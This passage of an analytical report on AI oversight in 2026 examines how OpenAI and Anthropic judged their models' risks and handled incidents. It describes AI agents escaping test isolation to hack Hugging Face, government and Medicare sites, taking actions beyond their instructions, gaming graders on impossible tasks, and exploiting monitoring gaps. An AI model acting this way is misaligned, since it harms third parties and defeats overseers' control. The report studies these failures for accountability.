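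The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members have discussed other departments, such as Energy, State or Defense. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with delaying a profitable model. The Atomic Energy Commission failed because of a similar conflict. Other departments could have conflicts too. The Energy Department has the nuclear expertise and the supercomputers, but it is building its own AI platform. The Pentagon wants models that refuse fewer orders. An independent agency would avoid these conflicts, though it would be further from the White House.

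Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. A new version could protect the centre's reports as well as its budget by requiring the Commerce Secretary to obtain an evaluation before restricting a model and to publish a summary within a few weeks. The secretary could still overrule the testers, but only in public. The compulsory government tests in the draft SAFE AI Act would give evaluators' findings roughly the weight that Frances Kelsey's questions had at the FDA.

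## How reliably developers have judged their own models

Government testers had little say over releases in 2026, so developers made most of the judgements that counted. OpenAI and Anthropic had to judge how dangerous their models were and whether they could control those models during testing. They know more about their models than anyone else, so they should have been good at both. Their record looks better on judging danger, though outsiders could check less of that record.

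### OpenAI's judgement of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the company's first model to do so.

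OpenAI published a summary of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

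Outsiders could check little of this at the time. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system in its announcement, and it ran the newer test internally. The maintainers of the affected software could at least confirm that the two unreported flaws were real.

The designation was fairly credible anyway, because it was inconvenient for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of the release and limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned customers its safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Astra's later success on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, also supports OpenAI's judgement, even if calling a model too dangerous to sell to everyone could be good advertising.

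OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for a release, and it had an interest in deciding that they were. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 requests still got past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch those.

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In its simulations based on the Hugging Face intrusion, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Four weeks later the UK institute published the opposite ranking from its own simulation, in which Astra attacked systems outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests created different incentives to misbehave, so both results may be right. But OpenAI had designed its test around its last accident, and such a test can easily miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

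### Anthropic's judgement of weapons risks

Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons CB-1, and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it judged the same of Claude Opus 5.5.

The second half of that conclusion had become harder to defend in June, with Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5 and its public version, described the company's decision on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

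Anthropic had also reworded the threshold not long before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, indicates that CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have crossed the old one.

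MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines the public evidence for the same judgement about a later model, Mythos 5.1. It notes that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, before Mythos 5 came out. Outsiders can read Anthropic's descriptions of its expert exercises, but they mostly have to trust them, because repeating the exercises would require similar experts and a model with its safeguards removed.

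Automated research provides a better test of Anthropic's judgement because METR had inside information. In July Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross that threshold, but METR's November review found it plausible that the company's models had done so by the middle of that month. Both thought the risk of catastrophe was low, so they disagreed more about when the warning was due than about the danger.

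### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Accidents raise three questions: whether the company knew what its models were doing, whether it acted, and whether it told others in time. In OpenAI's case the answers to the three differ a good deal, and most of the evidence about what it knew comes from its own account.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards, as testers often do, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got out anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI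 training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff began investigating after an alert about a different part of the company's network. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

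The company had received several warnings before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

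By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The company acknowledges that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

People at OpenAI knew much of what they needed to know, but their warnings did not reach the leaders responsible for handling incidents. In early July, those leaders did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. This breakdown occurred inside the company, whereas at Boeing the test results on the 737 MAX never reached the regulator.

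OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not help much either. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower. The company described the research model as similar to Sol in scale. The agents were therefore able to cause a serious breach without a "Critical" rating, which would have required those safeguards.

OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. The company believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, which would mean that it monitored its customers' agents more closely than some of its own.

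The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and complained that the models' safety filters got in the way. The attacking agents had been running without those filters.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

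The investigators also suggested why it happened. Between 30% and 40% of the programs in the test were probably impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the software that marked their work, and shared what they found. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. At least one declined because it considered the attack malicious.

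OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR was satisfied that the report made clear any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions.

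The three researchers also had too much material to read, with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore relied for much of the analysis on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

The investigation's most important limit for judging OpenAI is that it covered the agents' conduct but not the company's response. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue after the June alert. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation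 Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

METR has since asked for more access too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including running the models themselves, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Even the narrower investigation was worthwhile, because the public learned far more about the agents' motives than it would have from OpenAI alone. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to settle questions about the data and run more experiments, and then to study a fuller set of records.

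### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI acted firmly once it knew what had happened. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

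No law required OpenAI to take these steps, but they were not enough. The company restarted its largest training run in late August because it judged that its new safety requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a research model got outside its limits again, using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. That is probably a misprint for 20 September, since The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

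At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays BBC reporting, also mentions that OpenAI had postponed a new model over safety concerns. This is the best example of a developer's knowledge working as its supporters hope, since the company found the fault before customers had the model and held back the release because of it.

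Anthropic also showed some restraint. On 31 August it announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Halting those evaluations made another escape less likely but also reduced the new evidence about what the models could do.

*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on 23 October, adds evidence about the company's second pause. It describes OpenAI moving frontier training offline and having its strongest models try to break out. The models found unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. OpenAI reported that it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

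A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

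### Telling the people affected

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

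The email was 83 days late. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, but for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the agency. During those 29 days its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. The same outlet, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's staff used AI to write parts of the email. The Australian government was also slow. The agency's security team did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

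*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat of the breaches. He also admitted that it should have informed those affected much earlier.

American agencies also waited. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, including those of the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents do not appear to have revealed any non-public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that Transluce, an outside evaluator, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's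 site. OpenAI had not confirmed Transluce's finding.

Anthropic also disclosed problems late. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems roughly three months or more after they happened. Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary engineering mistake that knowing a model well does not prevent.

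Reporting such incidents was still voluntary for companies in Australia, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including deadlines for reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models itself. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that tell the authorities promptly can expect some protection from penalties, and OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the Medicare breach.

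A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. A 15-day limit like California's, if counted from when OpenAI recorded the breach, would have brought the news to Canberra about two weeks sooner, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice what its agent had done in June.

### Two readings of the record

Defenders of developer leadership can point out that OpenAI found the Medicare breach, which the Australian government had apparently missed. Only the company had the records of its agents' actions, and it searched them without a legal order. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also published a detailed account of its mistakes, gave outsiders access and gave up weeks of training. A company threatened with heavy penalties might have searched less thoroughly for old incidents.

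Critics can answer that Hugging Face had to discover an attack that OpenAI could have prevented, and was already dealing with the damage when OpenAI began to improve its controls. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

The critics are right about prevention, since OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before July and its August repairs did not prevent the September escape. But no outsider could have reconstructed these incidents without the company's records, so the defenders are right about what happened afterwards. OpenAI's superior knowledge helped it explain its accidents, but the company did not notice them quickly or, in Australia's case, report them quickly.

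Nobody can work out from this record how often developers miss something, because it includes only incidents that came to light. It also makes companies that search their files look worse than those that don't, since a developer that has announced no breaches may have had none or may not have checked.
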